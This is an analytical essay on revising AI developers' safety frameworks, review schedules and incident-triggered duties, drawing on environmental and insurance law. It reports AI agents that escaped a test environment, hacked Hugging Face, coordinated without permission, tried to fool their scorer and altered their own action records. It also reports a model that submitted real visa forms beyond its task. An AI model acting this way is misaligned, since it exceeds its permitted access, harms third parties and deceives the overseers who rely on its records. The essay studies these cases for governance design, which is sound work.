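Other features of the Montreal Protocol would be much harder to reproduce for AI. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling the substitutes. Richer countries paid developing ones to switch, and members could not trade the listed chemicals with non-members. Scientists can also check compliance from air samples, which would not reveal what an AI laboratory is training. In 2018, they found that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Members could also express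 the damage from each chemical as a single number, its ozone-depleting potential, but there is no common unit for the harm from a cyberattack and the harm from a delusion.

### Late reviews of air quality standards

The US Clean Air Act seems to impose a stronger duty. The EPA must review its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, and make whatever revisions are appropriate. The standards cover six common pollutants, including lead, ozone and fine particles.

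The EPA has usually missed the deadline. It left its 1978 lead standard unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after a court had ordered it to finish the review. It completed reviews of its carbon monoxide standard in 1994 and 2011, but had not completed another by 2025. It finished reviews of its particle standards in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, and lawsuits set the dates for three of those.

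In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1989), a federal appeals court held that such lawsuits could make the EPA formally decide whether to revise a standard, but could not dictate the decision. The agency had published its scientific review of sulphur dioxide but never said whether it would revise the standard. In practice, a duty to decide, unlike a duty only to review, lets a court require that decision. Without the lawsuits, the EPA could have gone on studying lead indefinitely, as it did with hazardous pollutants before 1990.

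Even late reviews found new dangers. In the 1990s, researchers linked deaths to particles much smaller than those the existing standard was designed to control, and the EPA set a separate limit for these fine particles in 1997. But the reviews cover only pollutants already on the list, and the agency hasn't added one since lead in 1976.

A quick review can also lead to a legal challenge. The EPA tightened the limit for fine particles in February 2024, just over three years after its previous decision. In November 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to strike down the new limit, arguing that the agency had skipped the thorough review the Clean Air Act requires. A duty to decide should therefore allow a quick partial review when new evidence concerns a single point. Otherwise, opponents may use the requirement for a full review to challenge the result.

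### Insurance that ends every year

Yearly expiry makes insurance policies easy to change, but it can also take cover away just when customers have discovered that they need it.

Before September 2001, most American commercial property policies neither named nor excluded terrorism. The attacks on the World Trade Center were therefore another case of silent cover, and they cost insurers more than $30 billion. Many contracts with reinsurers, which insure the insurers, expired that December, and reinsurers excluded terrorism from the new ones. Insurers then asked state regulators for permission to exclude it too, and 45 states had agreed by early 2002. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it $150 million for $6.9 million.

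Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The Act requires insurers to offer commercial customers terrorism cover, and in return the government pays part of the losses from a very large attack. Congress meant the programme to last three years while the market recovered, but extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019.

The expiry dates gave Congress regular chances to change the terms, which it might otherwise have left alone. Insurers' losses from an attack must now reach $200 million before the government pays anything, up from $5 million at first, and the government's share of losses above each insurer's deductible has fallen from 90% to 80%. The definition of terrorism originally covered only attackers acting for foreign interests, and in 2007 Congress extended it to include domestic attacks.

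In 2014 Congress missed the deadline to renew the federal terrorism insurance programme, which lapsed for twelve days. Some insurers had prepared for this with clauses that withdrew terrorism cover if the programme ended, so a business could have lost its cover because Congress was late. No attack happened during the lapse, and the government has never had to pay a claim under the programme.

The programme will expire on 31 December 2027 unless Congress extends it a fifth time. Almost every annual policy sold in 2027 will run past that date, so insurers and their customers need to know well before then whether it will be extended. They have lobbyists to press Congress for a decision, as do property developers and banks that lend on large buildings. An AI safety commitment with an expiry date would have no similar group pressing for its renewal. Most of the people it protects don't know that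 they rely on it, and the AI developer might be happy to see it lapse.

### How the laboratories have revised their frameworks

AI developers revise their frameworks when they choose to. One can compare these revisions by how they change the company's duties. A revision is *widening* if a harm, attacker, model or decision now triggers a duty that it didn't trigger before. It is *narrowing* if a duty disappears, starts later or covers fewer cases. It is *clarifying* if it settles the meaning of existing words, or if the company's summary shows no clear direction. Counting unclear changes as clarifying somewhat favors the company. A revision can have more than one label.

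Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still current in November 2026 and includes a changelog that goes back to the first version.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Reduces autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint. Lengthens the interval between full assessments from three months to six. | Widening and narrowing |
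| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. Drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance. | Widening and narrowing |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the security standard. | Narrowing |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause. Removes radiological and nuclear risks. Adds sabotage by AI, Risk Reports and a safety roadmap. | Widening and narrowing |
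| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Specifies that the research threshold means doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. | Clarifying |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. | Widening |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. | Clarifying |
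| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Excludes one case from the research threshold. Limits who must see unredacted Risk Reports. Requires Anthropic to disclose redactions. | Narrowing and widening |

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, including five times in 2026. Half of the revisions both widened and narrowed the policy, so the record is not a steady retreat. But classifying revisions as widening or narrowing doesn't measure their importance, and dropping the commitment to pause matters far more than a rule about disclosing redactions.

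Anthropic's first policy set a timetable for testing models, but not for revising the policy itself. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that the extra days had improved the tests and that rushed tests were worse, which is plausible, and it deserves some credit for reporting so small a lapse. But Anthropic was free to extend its own deadline, whereas the EPA can be sued for missing one.

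The research threshold shows how repeated clarification can change a commitment. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. One could argue that AI had dramatically accelerated research, but Version 3.4 doesn't count this case because overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch progress that feeds on itself, whereas a steady trend might just continue. The definition is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that such thresholds began as simple statements and have become more detailed, and finds it odd that Anthropic's main list of threats still leaves out cyberattacks.

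The other two companies have revised their frameworks less often.

| Developer | Date | Main changes | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | First version | – |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | Removes persuasion. Moves nuclear and radiological risks to a lower tier. Adds research into sandbagging and undermining safeguards. | Narrowing and widening |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | First version | – |
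| Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025 | Adds recommended security levels and an approach to models that deceive their developers. | Widening |
| Google DeepMind | 22 September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation. Sharpens the definitions of its capability levels. | Widening and clarifying |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | Adds lower capability levels in some areas. | Widening |

Google DeepMind's record looks the best of the three by this measure, but its duties were looser to begin with, so it had less to withdraw. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The new definitions could exclude some cases as well as clarify others.

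OpenAI's 2025 revision drew objections for dropping persuasion, but Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts welcomed its clearer categories and its attention to autonomous replication. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

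One gap in that version had a useful default. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to models at its Critical level. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards. When Astra seemed close to that level for hacking in August 2026, OpenAI paused a significant share of its work on the model, Constantin reported, though some continued under tighter security. A drafter who can't yet specify a duty can name what must stop until it is specified.

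OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety framework that month after the Hugging Face breach and the finding about Astra, not because a review was due, although most of the framework dated back to 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and intended to involve external organisations.

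### Yearly reviews under the EU code and SB 53

Two sets of rules now require developers to review their frameworks on a schedule. Under the EU's code of practice, a company must assess its framework every twelve months after it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate. It must check whether the framework is good enough and whether the company has followed it, and plan how to fix any failures. It must also repeat the risk assessment for its most capable models more often. METR's template, which is based on the code, sets this at every six months, unless the model and its uses haven't changed or a better model is due within a month.

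California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but one that reviews its framework and changes nothing doesn't have to explain why.

Both reviews cover only the definitions that a company writes for itself, such as its capability levels and any risks it has added. A company's yearly assessment cannot change what the AI Act means by "systemic risk" or add a fifth risk to the four that every signatory of the code must assess. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage revisions of the code "as appropriate", with no set date. The yearly recommendations from California's Department of Technology also do not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

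The required yearly reviews may also not cover the best-known frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the companies use to make most of their decisions about the gravest risks. Each company has a separate document for its legal obligations, and that is the only one the reviews clearly cover. A legislature could close this gap by requiring a yearly review of every document that a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

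### Was Anthropic right to drop its commitment to pause?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the most disputed revision in either table. Until February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it lacked them. It withdrew that commitment, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace of AI development.

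In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund write that their first reaction was rather negative but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used an exception for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, as it did. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company won't follow.

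A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the commitment had been conditional for some time before Anthropic dropped it, though a reader of only the main text could easily have missed this.

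Critics care more about what people believed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund partly agree, saying that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. This criticism seems right even if the new policy is better. An employee who joined Anthropic because of the promise, or an official who thought voluntary commitments made a law less urgent, can't go back and decide differently.

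Williams and Freund also list objections to the new version. Dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies may copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. It could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also note that the rewrite removed references to cyber operations without explanation, although cyber operations had never been a full category. Five months later, according to Constantin, Anthropic said that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests.

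Events since then support both sides. The new policy produced more outside scrutiny than the old one. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its August 2026 Risk Report, and METR publicly disagreed with part of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the research threshold. That was a week after Anthropic redefined the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the private report's figures, just short of the doubling the policy requires. Zinner also reports that most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic is also meeting some of its voluntary goals. Its *Frontier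 Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, nearly three months early, it finished an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards.

Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This fits another of Anthropic's arguments for the rewrite, that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold met if doing so could force it to stop. Anthropic might well have been slower to announce this under the old policy.

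But the announcement also shows that the rewrite weakened Anthropic's security commitment. The 2025 policy would have required security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves for AI that dramatically accelerated research. Anthropic now only recommends this for the industry. For itself, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its AI development closely and report on the results. The revision removed the most expensive duty about nine months before the company said it had reached the threshold that would have triggered it.

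Three weeks later, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November). Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, so this counts in the company's favour, and it suggests that a developer can be more careful than its policy requires. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, describes its recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Under version 3.4, Anthropic may pause and resume releases whenever it thinks fit.

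## Duties that start when something unforeseen happens

A yearly review does little about a harm that appears the week after the meeting. Drafters can deal with this by making an event start the duties, whatever the date. Alder could promise this:

> If an Alder model causes serious harm, or takes a significant action that nobody instructed, whoever discovers it will tell the safety committee within 24 hours. Alder will stop the activity until the committee allows it to resume. Within 30 days, the committee will publish a finding on what happened and whether this policy covered it. If the policy did not cover it, the board will amend the policy within 90 days or publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged.

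A complete clause for unforeseen events has five steps: an event, a report, a temporary measure, a finding and a change to the text. The temporary measure comes before the finding because an investigation can take weeks, and the harm may continue in the meantime. The change to the text comes last because the first account of an incident is often wrong. Most clauses leave out at least one of these steps, usually the temporary measure or the deadline for changing the text.

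### Triggers that don't name a harm

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications with the US government. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

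Alder's clause would apply to the unwanted visa applications because the model did something significant that nobody had told it to do. No drafter would have put them on a list of harms. A trigger based on severity would also have missed them, because nobody got hurt.

With delusions, by contrast, a chatbot that flatters a troubled user may be doing roughly what its developer expected, so nothing looks surprising until the user ends up in hospital. A trigger based on severity still applies, whether or not anyone had thought of delusions. Alder's clause uses both triggers because each covers cases that the other misses.

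American agencies have adopted a definition of AI "control incidents" based on surprise. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) The definition doesn't mention any type of harm. The practices are voluntary and include notifying the government.

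People revise their memories after a surprise. After an incident, someone at Alder will probably point out that the company always knew its models might misbehave. Toxic waste law offers a good solution to this problem.

### Reopening a Superfund settlement

Companies that settle with the EPA under the Superfund law want to know that they have finished paying for a cleanup, so the EPA promises not to sue them again over the site. Since 1986, the law has required most of these promises to include an exception, called a reopener, for conditions that were unknown when the EPA certified that the cleanup was complete.

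Suppose a company spends $20 million removing solvents from a factory site under a settlement with the EPA, which certifies the work in 2005. In 2026, tests find PFOA in the groundwater. Under the usual terms, the EPA can reopen the settlement if it finds that a condition or information is new to it and, together with what it already knew, shows that the cleanup does not protect health or the environment. The EPA can then order more work or sue for the cost, even if the company hid nothing.

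The standard settlement also counts as known whatever the EPA's official file on the site contained at the date of certification, so nobody has to reconstruct what officials suspected at the time. This rule gives the company a reason to tell the EPA about every barrel it remembers burying, because the EPA can't later treat a problem in the file as unknown and reopen the settlement over it.

Alder could copy this by publishing a risk assessment before each release and treating anything that isn't in it as unforeseen. The entries would have to be specific, because if Alder could list "the model may behave unexpectedly", nothing would count as unforeseen.

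Reopeners with a stricter test can be hard to use. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon agreed in 1991 to pay $900 million for damage to natural resources. The settlement, which was not made under Superfund, let the governments claim up to $100 million more for damage they could not reasonably have known about or anticipated. In 2006 they asked for $92 million to deal with oil still under the beaches. Exxon refused to pay, and the governments gave up the claim in 2015. A test of what people could have anticipated is more likely to lead to years of argument than a test of what was in the file.

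A reopener would be much weaker without a scheduled review to find the new facts that trigger it. Where waste remains on a site, for example, the EPA must check at least every five years that the cleanup still works.

### DuPont's twenty years of silence

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a business that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA "immediately" if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days in ordinary cases and 24 hours in an emergency. The duty applies even without proof of harm, and it isn't limited to a list of diseases or chemicals.

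PFOA should have been an easy case for reporting. In 1981, DuPont learned that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker at its West Virginia plant to the fetus. By 1991, it knew that PFOA in local drinking water exceeded the company's own guideline for the community. It reported neither finding to the EPA at the time. The agency found out in 2001, when a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of local residents sent it the company's documents.

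The EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004, and the company settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Most of the project money went to research on how related chemicals break down, and $1.25 million went to science teaching in local schools. The EPA called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case.

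DuPont earned about $2 billion that year, so the settlement cost it roughly three days' profit. The maximum penalty of $25,000 a day would have come to more than $180 million for a single failure lasting 20 years. A company comparing the two figures might reasonably decide to keep quiet and wait.

The wording of section 8(e) succeeded in covering PFOA when no regulator was watching it, decades before the EPA limited it in drinking water. But the section relied on the company to judge its own evidence, and DuPont maintained that it had no legal duty to report. Even after a company reports, the section does not require it to pause production, or the EPA to decide anything by a given date.

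### Telling the insurer early

Insurance contracts give people a better reason to report. Many claims-made policies let a customer notify the insurer of circumstances that may lead to a claim. If the customer does this during the policy period, the insurer treats a later claim from those circumstances as if it had been made during that period.

Suppose Alder learns in 2026 that its chatbot has encouraged several users' delusions, but nobody has sued yet. If Alder tells its insurer at once, a lawsuit in 2028 falls under the 2026 policy, even if the insurer excluded AI in 2027. If Alder waits, that lawsuit isn't covered. So early notice benefits the company that gives it, whereas a company that reports under section 8(e) mostly creates problems for itself. The insurer benefits too, because it learns about the problem before renewal and can set the premium accordingly.

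The exact wording matters. English courts have read "likely to give rise to a claim" as requiring at least a 50% chance of a claim, while "may give rise" requires a much lower chance. Notice must be reasonably specific. A customer can report a problem without knowing how far it extends, which lawyers call a hornet's nest notification, but it can't send the insurer a list of everything that might go wrong. In 2008, the Court of Appeal held that accountants who had sold tax-avoidance schemes were covered only for the particular concerns they had passed on, not for every fault in the schemes.

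An AI regulator could offer something similar. For example, it might not fine a developer for missing an unexpected danger if the developer reported it within days of discovering it, but would fine one that withheld the information.

### Reporting deadlines in California and the EU

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require developers to report incidents, but they define them differently.

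| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk. | Serious harm in which the model is directly or indirectly involved |
| First report | 15 days after discovery. 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
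| Later reports | None required | At least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services (for imminent danger, an appropriate authority) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU code defines reportable incidents by their results, whatever the cause. These include serious harm to mental health, so a chatbot that drove a user into psychosis could trigger a report within 15 days. SB 53 would probably not require a report in the same case, because it covers only catastrophes, stolen weights, loss of control and deceptive models.

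Both sets of rules cover reporting in much more detail than what must happen afterwards. Neither requires the developer to stop the activity as soon as it reports an incident, although the EU code's other duties might lead it to stop. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation. The US federal government may add a third set of rules. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.

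### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. To see their full abilities, it had switched off safeguards used in its customers' versions. Many copies of the models, working as agents, escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

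The incident is a useful test because the warnings began well before the break-in. The last column of the table shows how the clause at the start of this section applies.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did | What Alder's clause would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | Incident leaders were still unaware of the significance in early July. | A report within 24 hours and a stop |
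| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents. | On-call staff decided that the test could continue. | A stop until the safety committee allowed a restart |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. | It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. | The same, and a published finding within 30 days |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | It did not know. | Nothing until someone noticed |
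| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach. | It told Hugging Face, began containment and went public on 21 July. | A finding by 19 August, and a new text or reasons by 18 October |

Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and announced it on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

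On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published its preliminary findings and described the event as "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, it added that agents had also got into four accounts on other services, and that it had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. On 26 August, it published a full technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

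The explanation for the attack changed over those five weeks. OpenAI first thought that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to investigate, found that the agents could already produce the answers. Forlini reports that the agents were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get it to accept their solutions as honest, and that they altered records of their own actions to hide the cheating. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so it left out the warnings in May and June.

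California's officials said that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI. Nobody died or was injured, and the losses were presumably far below $1 billion. Altering records to fool a scorer looks a lot like deceiving the developer, but the Act also requires the deception to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and officials could easily decide that it did not. So a law written for dangerous AI did not require a report when AI agents escaped and attacked another company. GovAI adds that OpenAI notified EU authorities. Counted from the day OpenAI identified its agents, the code's five-day deadline for cyber breaches would have ended on 25 July, about a week before the Commission could enforce the underlying rules.

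### "Of all severity levels"

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Either capability triggers the duty to halt development.

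In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the research model looked "awfully like" a Critical model, and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, who thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion. But Johnson also noted that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not meet the "all severity levels" requirement if a model must show that it can exploit the most serious flaws too.

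Read literally, the phrase would oddly exclude a model that could exploit the most dangerous flaws but not trivial ones. The drafters presumably meant "up to the most severe". The second route doesn't contain the phrase and seems to fit better, since nobody had even given the agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack wasn't novel or that the target wasn't hardened.

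OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It later said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower High level, and that a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated as Critical. So it evidently didn't designate the research model as Critical, but neither announcement explained why. A halt would have changed little for that model, which OpenAI had already shut down. A finding with published reasons would still have been useful, because everyone could have learned what the threshold means before the next model came close to it.

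### From pause to release in 27 days

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the breach. OpenAI paused part of its work on the model. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

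On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its own announcement, OpenAI named the breach and Astra as the two developments that had made the work more urgent.

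The new rules included stronger isolation for tests and much wider monitoring. Under one of them, when the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Making a pause the default after a serious alert is probably the most useful of the changes.

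OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The same announcement concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release under the framework. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra.

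OpenAI deserves credit for slowing down when it knew only that it couldn't rule out the danger. But OpenAI itself judged both that the model had met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient, and it announced both judgments on the same day. The duty to halt therefore never applied to a model that OpenAI had publicly called Critical but not yet made safe enough.

OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, although it wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced the rewrite in August 2026, it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but it then released a Critical model under the old one. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting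 the safety of training runs and said OpenAI was working on a framework "to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI published an overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Neither document is a new Preparedness Framework.

### What a reopener would have added

OpenAI's 2025 framework contained two promises triggered by events. OpenAI would review its Tracked Categories periodically "or when we learn significant new information". If it found reasonable evidence that its safeguards were not working as expected, it would check that evidence and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. Both promises commit OpenAI to a review, but neither requires it to stop anything in the meantime or to reach a decision by a set date.

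A clause like Alder's would also have required OpenAI to stop the test in late May or June, publish a finding on whether the research model was Critical, and either change its framework by mid-October or explain why not. OpenAI voluntarily did much of this after July, including publishing a long report that few companies would want to publish. But it did not publish a finding on whether the model was Critical, and apparently it neither changed its framework by mid-October nor explained why it hadn't.

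The clause might still have failed in June. Someone at OpenAI looked at the alert and decided that it wasn't serious enough to stop the test. Under Alder's clause, an employee in the same position could decide that the agents' action wasn't "significant". The power to restart should therefore belong to someone other than the people running the test, and doubtful cases should count as incidents.

In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that new behaviour by agents does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is therefore developing triggers based on severity, along with rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. But its three examples of behaviour that should set off the triggers, which are getting round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and defeating other companies' security, all happened in July. If OpenAI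 comes to treat these examples as the definition, it will have written another closed list based on its last accident.

### Acting before the harm

Incident triggers impose duties only after something has gone wrong. If a model helped someone release a deadly virus, a finding within 30 days would come too late to prevent the release. For harms like that, a commitment needs tests and safeguards that apply beforehand, and a reopener can't replace them.

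The objection is weaker for a trigger based on surprise, because strange behaviour often comes before damage. OpenAI's team saw agents breaking the rules more than six weeks before the break-in, and DuPont had its first results two decades before the EPA heard about them. Learning about an incident at one company can also prevent harm at another. Axios reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during tests.

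Slow reporting is a more serious problem. The main attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, which is shorter than every reporting deadline in the table except the EU's two days and California's 24 hours. Reports to a regulator can help other people prepare, but only something like the 30-minute rule can interrupt an attack in progress.

False alarms cost money too. Suppose Alder runs 500 tests a month, ten of them raise an alert, and each resulting stop costs $100,000. The stops then cost $12 million a year. If they prevent one $200 million breach every five years, they save an average of $40 million a year and are clearly worth it. If a more sensitive monitor raised alerts on 100 tests a month, the stops would cost $120 million a year, and staff would soon learn to let flagged tests continue without checking them.

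Alder could also keep its costs down by not monitoring its tests, because it would then discover few incidents. Similarly, a chemical company that runs no studies has little to report under section 8(e). When OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on records of the tests it had left unmonitored, it found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. An incident clause should therefore also specify what the developer has to monitor, and treat a failure to monitor as an incident.

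## Who decides whether a new harm is covered

Alder's incident clause applies when a model takes a "significant" action that nobody instructed, so someone has to decide which actions are significant. If a model breaks into a company's servers, a tester who wants to finish the run may think the action wasn't significant, but the company would probably disagree. Most general words in a safety commitment leave room for similar disputes. The outcome can depend on whether the drafter makes the final decision or someone else can take the drafter to court.

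### Doubtful words in insurance policies

Insurers write their policies, and most customers can only accept or refuse them. Courts partly make up for this with a rule called *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". If a clause has two reasonable meanings, the court chooses the one that is worse for the party that wrote it.

In *Houghton v Trafalgar Insurance* (1954), a driver had an accident while six people were in the car, which was designed for five. The policy excluded accidents while the car carried "any load in excess of that for which it was constructed", and the insurer argued that the sixth person was an excess load. The English Court of Appeal ruled for the driver. "Load" could include passengers, but the exclusion could also apply only to vehicles with a weight limit, such as lorries, and an insurer that wants to exclude crowded cars can easily say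 so.

This rule is useful for new harms because the wording is most likely to be unclear in those cases. But it applies only when there is real doubt about the meaning, so Rockliffe Hall could not use it to make "plague" cover every epidemic just because the insurer had written the list. In 2019, the US Supreme Court treated the rule as a last resort, for use only when ordinary interpretation has failed. English judges give it little weight when businesses with similar bargaining power have negotiated a contract. In 2017, the Court of Appeal refused to use it to help property developers whose engineers had excluded liability for "any claim in relation to asbestos".

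Some American courts go further and protect a customer's reasonable expectations even when the wording is clear. In *C & J Fertilizer v. Allied Mutual* (1975), burglars stole chemicals from a warehouse in Iowa. The policy defined burglary as a break-in that left visible marks on the outside of the building, because the insurer wanted to avoid paying for thefts by employees. These burglars had forced an outer door without marking it and had damaged only an inner one, but the evidence pointed to outsiders. Iowa's Supreme Court ruled for the warehouse's owner because nobody buying burglary insurance would expect cover to depend on whether the burglar left marks on the outside of the building.

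Iowa's courts later confined this doctrine to terms that are bizarre or oppressive, that undo something the parties expressly agreed to, or that defeat the main purpose of the policy. Many other states apply it only to ambiguous wording, where it adds little to *contra proferentem*, and English law has no equivalent doctrine. This caution makes sense because if a judge can override clear words, an insurer can't know what it has sold and will charge every customer for the uncertainty.

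### Old statutes and new problems

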